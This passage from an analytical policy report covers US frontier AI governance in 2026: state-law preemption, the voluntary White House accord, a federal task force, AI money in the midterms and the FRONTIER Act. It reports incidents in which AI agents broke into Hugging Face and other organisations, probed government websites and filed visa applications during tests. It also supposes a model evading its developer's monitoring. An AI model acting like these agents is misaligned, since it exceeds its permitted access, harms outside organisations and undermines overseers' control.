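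A Justice Department memo of October 13 then moved the AI Litigation Task Force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which coordinates criminal and civil cases and works with the White House, according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*. Trump's order had made challenging state laws the old group's "sole responsibility". That work is now likely to compete for lawyers with prosecutions of people who use AI to commit crimes.

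### One national rule or state experiments

A developer sells the same model across the country, so it may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Californian legislators can then affect customers in Texas who never voted for them. Fifty state laws can also use different definitions and deadlines, and one federal agency could afford more technical experts than most states. These are reasonable arguments for federal law even for people who think AI is dangerous, since a catastrophe would affect more than one state.

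Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that displacing state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue. Wagener assumes that without state laws businesses would adopt AI faster, become more productive and pay more tax.

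Almost 94% of the estimate therefore depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. If state laws slowed adoption only half as much as Wagener assumes, and tax revenue changed in proportion, the total would fall to roughly $320 billion. A full estimate would also subtract the cost of any harm that state laws would have prevented. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 but only 131 enacted, about 12%, and many state AI laws cover narrow subjects such as deepfakes. The order's argument about start-ups is also weak for frontier laws, which exempt start-ups from their main duties.

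Supporters of state laws rely on Blackburn's point that Congress has repeatedly failed to act. States can also try different designs while nobody knows which works best, and officials elsewhere can compare Illinois's compulsory audits with California's voluntary ones. Both sides can cite Colorado's experience. Many people thought the state's law was unworkable, and the state corrected it before it took effect, but businesses spent two years preparing for duties that never applied.

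Frontier AI is not ideal for experiments with state laws, because developers will probably adopt one set of practices nationwide, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one state's law. But state laws vary less than their number suggests, because New York's and Illinois's overlap so much with California's.

Some conservatives want a compromise. The America First Policy Institute supports a federal standard but would distinguish child-safety and transparency rules from what it calls Colorado-style "ideological mandates". If Congress drew the same distinction, the frontier laws might largely survive. The administration's proposals are less clear because they exempt child safety but do not mention transparency. Pending bills in Congress differ on whether to preserve stricter state rules.

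Meanwhile, states have kept legislating. In May 2026 CCIA wrote to Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, asking him to veto a broad AI bill and arguing that it would fragment the rules, but he signed the bill.

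## The 2026 agent incidents and the voluntary White House accord

While the administration was fighting state laws, AI agents from two leading American labs accessed computer systems without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites. The Associated Press reported that the company then paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in its new safeguards.

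These incidents fit Sabatier's description of an internal shock. They cast doubt on the light-touch coalition's beliefs a few weeks after it had kept federal testing voluntary, and they resembled what Bengio and colleagues had warned about in 2024. The companies admitted them, so nobody had to argue over whether they happened. By early December the White House had responded with a one-page voluntary accord and a task force, but Congress had passed no law in response.

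### How positions moved

Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to favour stronger rules before the attack. Both had supported the mandatory audits that Illinois adopted five days before the agents reached Hugging Face. In July, both endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, the AI employees' letter on slowing automated development. The letter and the first news of the attack came out in the same month, so the letter's timing alone is not enough to conclude that the incidents persuaded anyone.

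The September changes are easier to connect with the incidents. On September 9, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. The company had argued in 2024 that national security risks from AI were a federal matter, so asking for a federal rule was less of a reversal than it might seem. A national rule would also spare it from following several state laws if Congress barred states from setting stricter rules. But if OpenAI had wanted only uniformity, it could have asked for a voluntary standard instead of a mandatory one.

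Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed embedded evaluators (outside specialists who work inside a lab), coordination between companies on how fast they advance, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for its rivals. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged to match this commitment and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". A company can admit evaluators on its own, but it can also remove them later. Coordination on pace is harder, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products, so the companies might need the government's permission.

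Mark Zuckerberg disagreed. According to ETV Bharat, an Indian news outlet, he implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. The delay is evidence that a company can hold back a model by itself, but weaker evidence that every company would do so while a competitor was preparing a launch. Axios reported President Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president.

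The incidents had therefore influenced the two companies whose agents caused them, but had done little to change the stated views of the president, who could sign or veto a federal law.

### What the companies agreed to

On September 29 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. He signed his order renaming AI "super intelligence" the same day, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), so the term in the accord's title covers more than the superhuman systems that the Future of Life Institute wants governments to prohibit. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign the accord.

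The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the accord's text. Each company agreed to four layers of control. On December 3, officials met representatives of the six companies and set dates for them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates.

| Layer | What the company agreed to do | Date set in December |
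|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from hacking | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Have an outsider assess the same controls | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026 |
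| Board committee | Receive the teams' and auditors' reports and make sure that faults are fixed | "Aim" to meet by January 31, 2027 |

Suppose an auditor finds that a model can evade its developer's monitoring. The auditor reports this to the board committee, whose job is to make sure the company repairs the fault. If the committee decides the repair can wait, the accord gives no official the power to overrule it. In a similar case, the EU's AI Office could order a repair or a recall if the law covered the model.

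Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, according to the Associated Press, but none of its four layers includes a government overseer. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that the companies did not agree on a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Two labs could therefore pass audits of very different difficulty. The companies promised to meet regularly to develop common standards, which might make the audits more alike.

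Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Trump has called the accord "morally binding". It is not a law, however, and a company can abandon it without breaking one. The accord could still have an indirect legal effect, because the FTC has often treated broken privacy promises as deception. A lab that advertised its audits and then skipped them might face a similar complaint, although the commission would have to show that the promise mattered to customers. This is an inference from consumer law, and such a complaint would not help much against a lab that kept its promise by hiring a lenient auditor.

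Much of the accord overlaps with the California and Illinois laws, but it calls for an outside auditor about a year before the Illinois audits begin, and it makes a board committee directly responsible for repairs. It also commits Meta and xAI to an outside check, which is new information about two companies whose views on oversight had been hard to establish.

The accord contains nothing equivalent to Amodei's proposals on pace or international cooperation. That omission probably helped people who disagreed about a slowdown to sign the same document. Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step", and Musk signed it too. In Sabatier's framework, the companies compromised on a secondary matter, how a lab should check its own controls, and did not address the more basic question of whether the industry is moving too fast.

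The December dates are also less demanding than some coverage suggests. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, describes the January deadline as one for oversight standards. But the White House statement quoted by CNA refers to "minimum internal standards for internal controls", so the standards cover what happens inside each company. The first deadline was still four weeks away when the officials met, so nobody could yet judge whether the companies would keep to the timetable.

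### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced a government task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, in a social media post. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, leads it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other leaders as FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

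The Force adopted a charter at its first official meeting on October 15 (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It rests on the president's authority over his own officials. Congress did not create it, so Trump or a later president could dissolve it as quickly as Trump set it up. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, similarly said that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

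The White House has released little information about the Force's staff, and its four leaders all have other government jobs. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, and David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. Security advocates and the light-touch coalition therefore have people close to the decisions. Trump also told the Force to engage with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. The other coalitions may therefore be heard, but consultation gives them no vote on the Force's recommendations.

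The Force's main powers are to coordinate agencies, review how they learn about AI incidents and recommend changes. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the review includes what the government could do under its existing authorities. These authorities could matter more than the Force's own powers, because its leaders keep the powers of their offices. Ferguson's commission can investigate companies, and Michael helps direct the Pentagon's technology policy.

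The Force soon had a case to respond to. According to Stan, an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test. The leaders warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" and criticised late notification. Michael is to build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches and similar problems.

It is unclear what would happen to a lab that said nothing. The charter reportedly asks the Force to examine whether the law should require labs to notify the government, which suggests that they have no general federal duty to do so now. A federal system would be more useful for understanding how agents escape if it also collected the near misses that state laws leave out. This would be true even if the system began without penalties, because companies would then have less reason to hide near misses. A lab might still worry about being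 the only one with a record of failures if its rivals stayed silent.

At its first meeting, the Force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers, which Sacks was co-chairing in the spring. The council will study cyber and infrastructure risks, biological and other dual-use risks, and what the Force calls "model control and accountability". Bloomberg, citing a White House account, reported that attendees did not discuss new laws or rules. The advisers may still recommend some. But Sacks argued in May against reviews that might become compulsory, and the people who assess a risk can influence which remedies reach the president.

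The Force has 120 days to report. The report is due on February 1, 2027 if the 120 days began with Trump's announcement, or on February 12 if they began with the charter, as Gold describes. Either way, the companies should have their minimum internal standards in place before then, so the Force could examine them before recommending whether to go further.

Clayton and Kupor have both suggested that it might. InfoCom's *Ο Τραμπ ανακοίνωσε ομάδα για την AI μετά τη συμφωνία αυτορρύθμισης* (2026) reports that Clayton told The Wall Street Journal the group would examine existing law and discuss possible action by Congress. He compared AI controls with the risk models that financial companies developed with the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The comparison gives some support to a statute, because both regulators have legal powers to inspect and discipline the firms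 they work with.

MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* describes an October 12 CNBC interview in which Kupor suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and take enforcement action. The accord includes auditors who report to boards but does not give officials those powers. Kupor also opposed a broad slowdown, arguing that rival nations would carry on, and said existing product-liability law could hold developers responsible. Liability can compensate victims and encourage care, but it usually applies after an injury, which is late for the catastrophes that Bengio and colleagues fear.

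The Justice Department's parallel task force will be the department's main contact with Clayton's group. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that the task force will also advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Officials who draft an AI bill for the administration will therefore get legal advice from people instructed to keep the regulatory burden low.

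### The trade commission's inquiry

The FTC's inquiry has the most obvious legal force of any part of the federal response. An official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. The commission can demand documents and sue over unfair or deceptive practices. It cannot use that authority to license models, and a company might have a dangerous model without having misled or unfairly harmed anyone.

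Axios reported that the FTC's inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. If so, the incidents can explain at most why the commission widened the investigation or gave it more attention. Ferguson's two roles also complicate the politics. As FTC chairman, he can bring the Force evidence that signatories to the voluntary accord might not offer, but he is also helping to decide how the administration should treat companies that his own agency is investigating.

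### First step or substitute?

Supporters of the accord can argue that it was the most the shock could achieve with this president, and that it prepares the way for a law. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". California's SB 53 similarly turned published safety promises into legal duties. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective if the government and other major stakeholders take part. The December meeting modestly supports this view, since officials returned to the companies two months later and got dates from them.

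The less generous reading is that the accord gave Trump something to show a worried public and so made a statute less urgent. He described it as "self-policing". *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026), a law firm analysis, contrasts it with the June order, which at least let the government examine models before release, and says the White House "apparently went in the other direction". That overstates the contrast a little, because early access under the June order was also voluntary and the accord did not repeal that order. But on the day of the signing, Vance also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, questioned whether the task force would produce concrete protections or serve as a public-relations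 exercise.

The veto calculation from the start of this account shows how a voluntary agreement might weaken a later law. Suppose the president's ideal is 2 on the strictness scale, there are no federal duties (0) and Congress wants 8. He would sign any bill up to 4. If he believes the accord has already raised companies' conduct to 1, he compares each bill with 1 instead of 0 and signs nothing above 3. With these invented numbers, the accord improves companies' conduct now, but the strictest law its supporters can later get signed is one point weaker.

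The model can just as easily produce the opposite effect. If the audits persuade the president that outside checks are inexpensive and useful, and his ideal rises from 2 to 3, he would sign a bill up to 5. A rise of only half a point would offset the accord's reduction in how strong a bill he would sign. The model also implies, oddly, that an accord the president considers worthless relieves no pressure, because it doesn't change his view of the status quo. The model leaves out voters and legislators, who might still be satisfied by an accord he privately thought useless.

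The accord could have replaced a statute only if one had some chance of passing, which was doubtful in September. Trump opposed guardrails, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and members of Congress had introduced several competing proposals in response to the incidents. The accord may have removed pressure that would not have produced a law anyway, at least before the November elections.

European officials faced the same incidents with different legal options. The AI Office already had a law to use, and the British government had a bill before Parliament that it could amend. American officials had no comparable federal statute, and the president preferred an agreement. The powers and bills each government already had largely explain what it did next, though the labs' American ownership also gave Washington reasons for caution that Brussels and London did not share.

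*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. OpenAI had asked for mandatory rules only twenty days before signing it, and signing did not oblige the company to withdraw that request. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep lobbying for binding federal audits after their own auditors are in place, that will support the view that the accord is a first step. Critics will have much better evidence than they had in December if the companies start citing the accord as a reason for Congress to wait.

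## Campaign money and voters in the 2026 midterm elections

President Trump did not want a binding federal law on frontier AI, but on November 3, 2026, Americans elected a new House, a third of the Senate and most state governors. Sabatier noted that a coalition can gain formal authority by getting its allies elected. AI investors, developers and safety advocates spent more than $100 million that year trying to elect theirs. One author of a state AI law lost his race for Congress, and two others won theirs. Democrats won both houses of Congress.

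Much of the money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited sums from people, companies and unions. Super PACs date from court decisions in 2010 (Liberal.gr, *Meta*, 2025). A super PAC can advertise for or against a candidate, but it may not give the candidate money or coordinate its spending with the campaign. A federal super PAC must disclose its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

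### The main committees

Leading the Future, a political network started in August 2025, wants one national framework for AI instead of differing state rules. It has an affiliate for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, and a nonprofit, Build American AI, that can run policy advertisements without naming its donors. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network says it raised $125 million in 2025, but its main committee's FEC filing showed $50.3 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each that year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave $25 million.

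Public First Action and its affiliated committees support candidates who want more government oversight of AI. Its leaders are Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. By September it had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Both networks therefore depend heavily on people who profit from AI, and their contest was partly between rival labs and their investors.

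Meta concentrated on state elections, where the same amount of money has more effect. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* lists four super PACs, including one for Republicans and one for Democrats. Meta gave $45 million to its American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million to a committee for California, according to *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates* (Freeman, 2026). These committees work outside federal races, so their accounts are in state and tax filings instead of FEC records. In July and August they returned $25 million to Meta, which called the refunds "adjustments", according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026).

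The totals for the two federal networks come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story that NDTV Profit published soon after the vote. They are provisional because post-election reports to the FEC were not due until early December.

| | Leading the Future | Public First | Meta's committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz | Anthropic | Meta |
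| Money | At least $54 million spent | More than $63 million spent, by its own count | $65 million received, $25 million returned |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48 for Congress, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 for Congress | At least 3 of 5 for California's legislature |

The advertisements often did not mention AI. A committee benefits if the candidate it opposes loses for any reason, so it can campaign on whatever subject is most likely to sway voters. Think Big, for example, attacked Alex Bores over his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, even though a Palantir co-founder was among Leading the Future's donors. Election results are therefore a poor guide to what voters think of a candidate's AI policy.

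### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores, an author of New York's RAISE Act, ran for an open House seat in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to enter Congress. Leading the Future made him its first major target and spent $8 million against him through Think Big. Public First spent $15 million to support him.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow state legislator, on June 23, the same night Doug Fiefia won his primary in Utah. Lasher received about 39% of the vote and Bores about 35%. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third with about 10%.

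AI money alone cannot explain the defeat, because Bores received almost twice as much of it as his opponents spent attacking him. Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) reports that former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help Lasher. With Think Big's $8 million, that makes $18 million on Lasher's side, against Public First's $15 million for Bores. (Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race* gives a total of $27 million, which is less than the sum of these figures, so the counts must cover different spending.) Lasher also had the support of Jerry Nadler, who had held the seat for 34 years, and of Governor Kathy Hochul, his former employer. Israel was another prominent issue, although the main candidates largely agreed on it.

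The attacks may have helped Bores at first. In February he told CNN that constituents had never heard of him until they received the committee's text messages, according to Common Dreams' *Meta Drops $65 Million on Super PACs to Back Pro-AI Candidates* (2026). A candidate who is raising money has good reason to say this, but Jewish Insider also credited the AI committees with raising his profile. The gap was about four points and many things influenced the race, so the $8 million could have decided it or made no difference.

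Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for regulation, told WIRED that Leading the Future had also tried to "intimidate" politicians who might otherwise support AI safety. OpenAI employees protested after the primary, and Brockman withdrew a further donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. Guardrails Alliance, a committee formed in June to oppose Leading the Future, later spent more than $1 million against each of two congressional candidates, both of whom lost.

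### What the win rates measure

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of the time and Public First's won 59%, but these rates reflect which candidates each network chose as well as any influence it had. A committee that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance should expect 42 winners (38 + 4), even if its advertising persuades nobody. Leading the Future had 41 winners when Bloomberg counted.

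The network did choose many likely winners. For example, it backed Trump-endorsed candidates in the Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma Senate primaries, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). The Intercept analyzed FEC records and found that the two AI networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, according to HR NEWS. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

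Spending on a primary in a safe seat can still be effective, because the primary decides who goes to Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $1 million to help Melissa Bean defeat several left-wing Democrats in Illinois, and Public First spent at least $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won her primary in North Carolina. Their victories in November are not further evidence that the money worked, since almost any nominee of the same party would have won.

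Leading the Future did worse when it took risks. It and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Republicans it supported in competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina also lost. Public First, too, backed several Republicans who lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Both networks faced a national swing to the Democrats.

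A candidate may also accept help and then disagree with the donor. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and publicly backed state AI rules that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the largest beneficiaries of its spending, asked for "federal guardrails". A better measure of success would be how these politicians vote on bills, compared with similar politicians who received no money.

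### State races in California

The best evidence for the power of money comes from a smaller race. In April, Ada Briceño, a union leader, was ahead of her nearest Democratic rival for a seat in California's Assembly, according to her campaign's polling. Interest groups then spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting that rival, Mark Pulido, and she was eliminated in the June primary. CalMatters' *After Silicon Valley spending spree, more moderate Democrats are heading to the* (2026) reports that most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and a cryptocurrency billionaire. Two card rooms spent $500,000 supporting Briceño.

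Briceño blames the spending for her defeat. This is more plausible in her case than in Bores's, because the money was so one-sided and few voters know much about state legislative candidates. But Airbnb and the cryptocurrency industry have their own disputes with Californian legislators, so her defeat was not specifically a victory for the light-touch coalition on AI.

Meta's California committee also spent $2.6 million on five Democratic candidates for the legislature. At least three won, including a former Palantir executive who received most of the money. They will vote on any attempt to make California's voluntary audits mandatory. CalMatters found that the backlash against technology money elsewhere in the country had not reached these races.

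### The national result and the exit polls

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December 1, Democrats had secured at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with three undecided, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They had also gained six governorships, for a total of 30. Trump remained president, which limits what the new majorities can pass.

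Lau and colleagues wrote that voters appeared to have given legislators a mandate on AI policy, citing an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called the issue "crucial" (23%) or a "major" factor (33%) in their vote for Congress. But accounts of the question differ. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says that it was about "AI and data centers", whereas Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, mention only data centers. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports a similar result for "AI data centers". A voter worried about electricity prices and a voter worried about escaped agents could both have answered "crucial".

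Each voter could also call several issues crucial or major. In CBS News (2026) results, about nine in ten voters said government corruption was a major factor, and a similar share said the same about the cost of living, so 56% is fairly low by comparison.

When asked what drove their vote, only 1% of voters in a post-election poll by the Republican firm Cygnal named AI, the lowest of any option, according to Brent Buchanan, who runs the firm. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that AI companies ranked alongside health insurers and drug companies when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on. These results are compatible, since many people can care about AI and want politicians to act on it without choosing a candidate because of it.

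Democrats had many other advantages. CBS News (2026) attributed their victory mainly to voters' discontent with the economy and with Trump. Most voters said that his tariffs had hurt the economy and that attacking Iran was a mistake, and early exit polls put his approval at 38%. Most Republicans opposed a data centre in their own area but still voted Republican. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott announced a halt to new data-centre permits and still lost, though his opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the halt was "in name only".

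*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) offers better evidence of a connection. In its August survey of 1,000 adults, opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democratic candidates, even after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. This is still a correlation, and some people may have turned against data centres because Democratic politicians did, or because they disliked Trump, who promoted them.

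### The data-centre measures

Voters in ten states voted on 41 local measures on data centres, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them. They approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, a small town in North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement. Other counts are slightly higher because people classify the measures differently.

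Many data centre ballot measures were limited in scope. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) found that several applied only to sites using more than 25 megawatts of power, or only for a period such as 180 days. In Ohio, Trenton voters banned data centres above 25 megawatts with 80% of the vote, and Sunbury voters banned large sites with 79%, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Other measures in the state were outright bans. Most projects that already have permits will go ahead.

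These places were not a random sample of the country. Some measures reached the ballot because residents had already organised against a nearby project, as in Trenton, where developers had proposed two. But the results agree with the NBC poll, in which 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, so opposition is widespread.

It is much less clear that these voters want a frontier AI regulator. When the survey researchers asked people to explain their opposition, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% noise and other effects on daily life, and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. A law that made data centres pay for their own power and water could satisfy many of these people without requiring anyone to examine an AI model. A town council can refuse a building permit, but it has no authority to inspect the models a company trains,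 and the company can build elsewhere.

In a May 2025 survey more relevant to oversight, more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy, according to Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026). That suggests broad support for regulation, which the agent incidents of 2026 may have increased. But these voters could prefer any of the institutions the coalitions have proposed, from a licensing agency to stronger consumer protection.

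The election gave some advocates of oversight a vote in Congress. Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI law, both won House seats with Public First's help. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, responded that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". That threshold helps anyone who only wants to block a bill, but Leading the Future also wants a federal law to displace state rules, and that law would need 60 votes too.

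## Competing bills in Congress for a federal overseer

Members of Congress proposed several federal overseers for frontier AI before the election. The most detailed proposal came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It went through three versions between June and November 2026, and by December Obernolte had not accepted the last one. Any version will need Republican votes in the Senate, and then either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

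### The June draft and its freeze on state laws

On June 4, Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, with two more House members from each party. The draft would have made CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, the overseer. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, it would have written CAISI into law, let it pay technical experts more than ordinary civil servants, and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. That is ten times its current allocation, though Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

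Developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have had to publish a safety framework and hire a private auditor licensed by CAISI. The auditor would have checked whether the company followed its framework, as auditors in Illinois will from 2028, and also judged whether the framework was good enough. If a model later caused a loss, nobody could have sued the auditor who had approved the developer. This immunity might have attracted good auditors who would otherwise fear a ruinous lawsuit, but it would have left the risk of losing their licence as their main reason to be careful.

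The draft would also have displaced, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). State attorneys general could have enforced the new federal duties.

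Safety groups attacked the freeze at once. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake", and ARI ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. The Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but also opposed the freeze. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Utah's Doug Fiefia, signed a letter warning that technology companies would use the clause in court to strike down other state measures, Broadband Breakfast reported.

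In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft traded away child-safety and civil-rights laws "for nothing in return". That claim was too strong, because the draft exempted general laws and laws on how people use AI, and it imposed audits that most states do not require. The state lawmakers' complaint is harder to answer. For example, a state might forbid chatbots from encouraging self-harm. The state would call this a rule about use, but a company that could comply only by retraining its model might persuade a judge that the rule regulated development.

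### The FRONTIER Act

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft covered so many subjects that, as a single bill, it could have gone to eight House committees. Its authors therefore split it up. On July 23 the safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) shows how much they had changed the draft in seven weeks.

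A new under secretary of commerce for AI security replaced CAISI as the overseer. An under secretary outranks the director of a testing center and would write the rules as well as license the auditors. But the commerce secretary would choose this official, so the overseer's independence would depend partly on someone the president can dismiss. Meanwhile, the House Science Committee had approved a separate Obernolte bill to establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

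The bill also changed which companies it covered. A "large" developer is one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both measured over three years. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion. A start-up that had earned $60 million and spent $1.5 billion on AI development would count as large, although the June draft would not have covered it. Large developers need an annual compliance audit. Very large ones must also retain a licensed verification organisation, which can see unredacted records at any time and judges whether the company's precautions are adequate.

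Under the bill, precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so a verifier who compared only expected values would pass it. Bengio and colleagues would probably object to accepting a 1% chance of a disaster on that scale. The definition does not specify how to weigh rare disasters, so much of the standard would depend on the under secretary's rules and the verifiers' methods.

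The largest addition was an emergency power, which works in stages:

1. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can also act without a referral.
2. The secretary can issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model for up to 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too close.
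3. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary needs a fresh finding to renew it.
4. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington.

Together, one provisional and one final order could stop a model for 135 days. Disobeying could cost a company up to $10 million a day. Under the bill, no other federal official could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophe. This would also limit improvised measures such as the June export ban on Anthropic's models, unless officials gave a different reason for them.

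The drafters probably did not add this power in response to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on July 21, and the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a print date of July 22. They may have been thinking of Mythos.

Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* attributes the narrowing of the preemption clause to seven weeks of feedback. The July bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The clause is narrower than the freeze, but the summary gives no expiration date. The word "new" suggests that existing state laws would survive, yet the summary describes the clause as aimed at statutes like California's SB 53, so a court might have to decide whether it covers existing laws.

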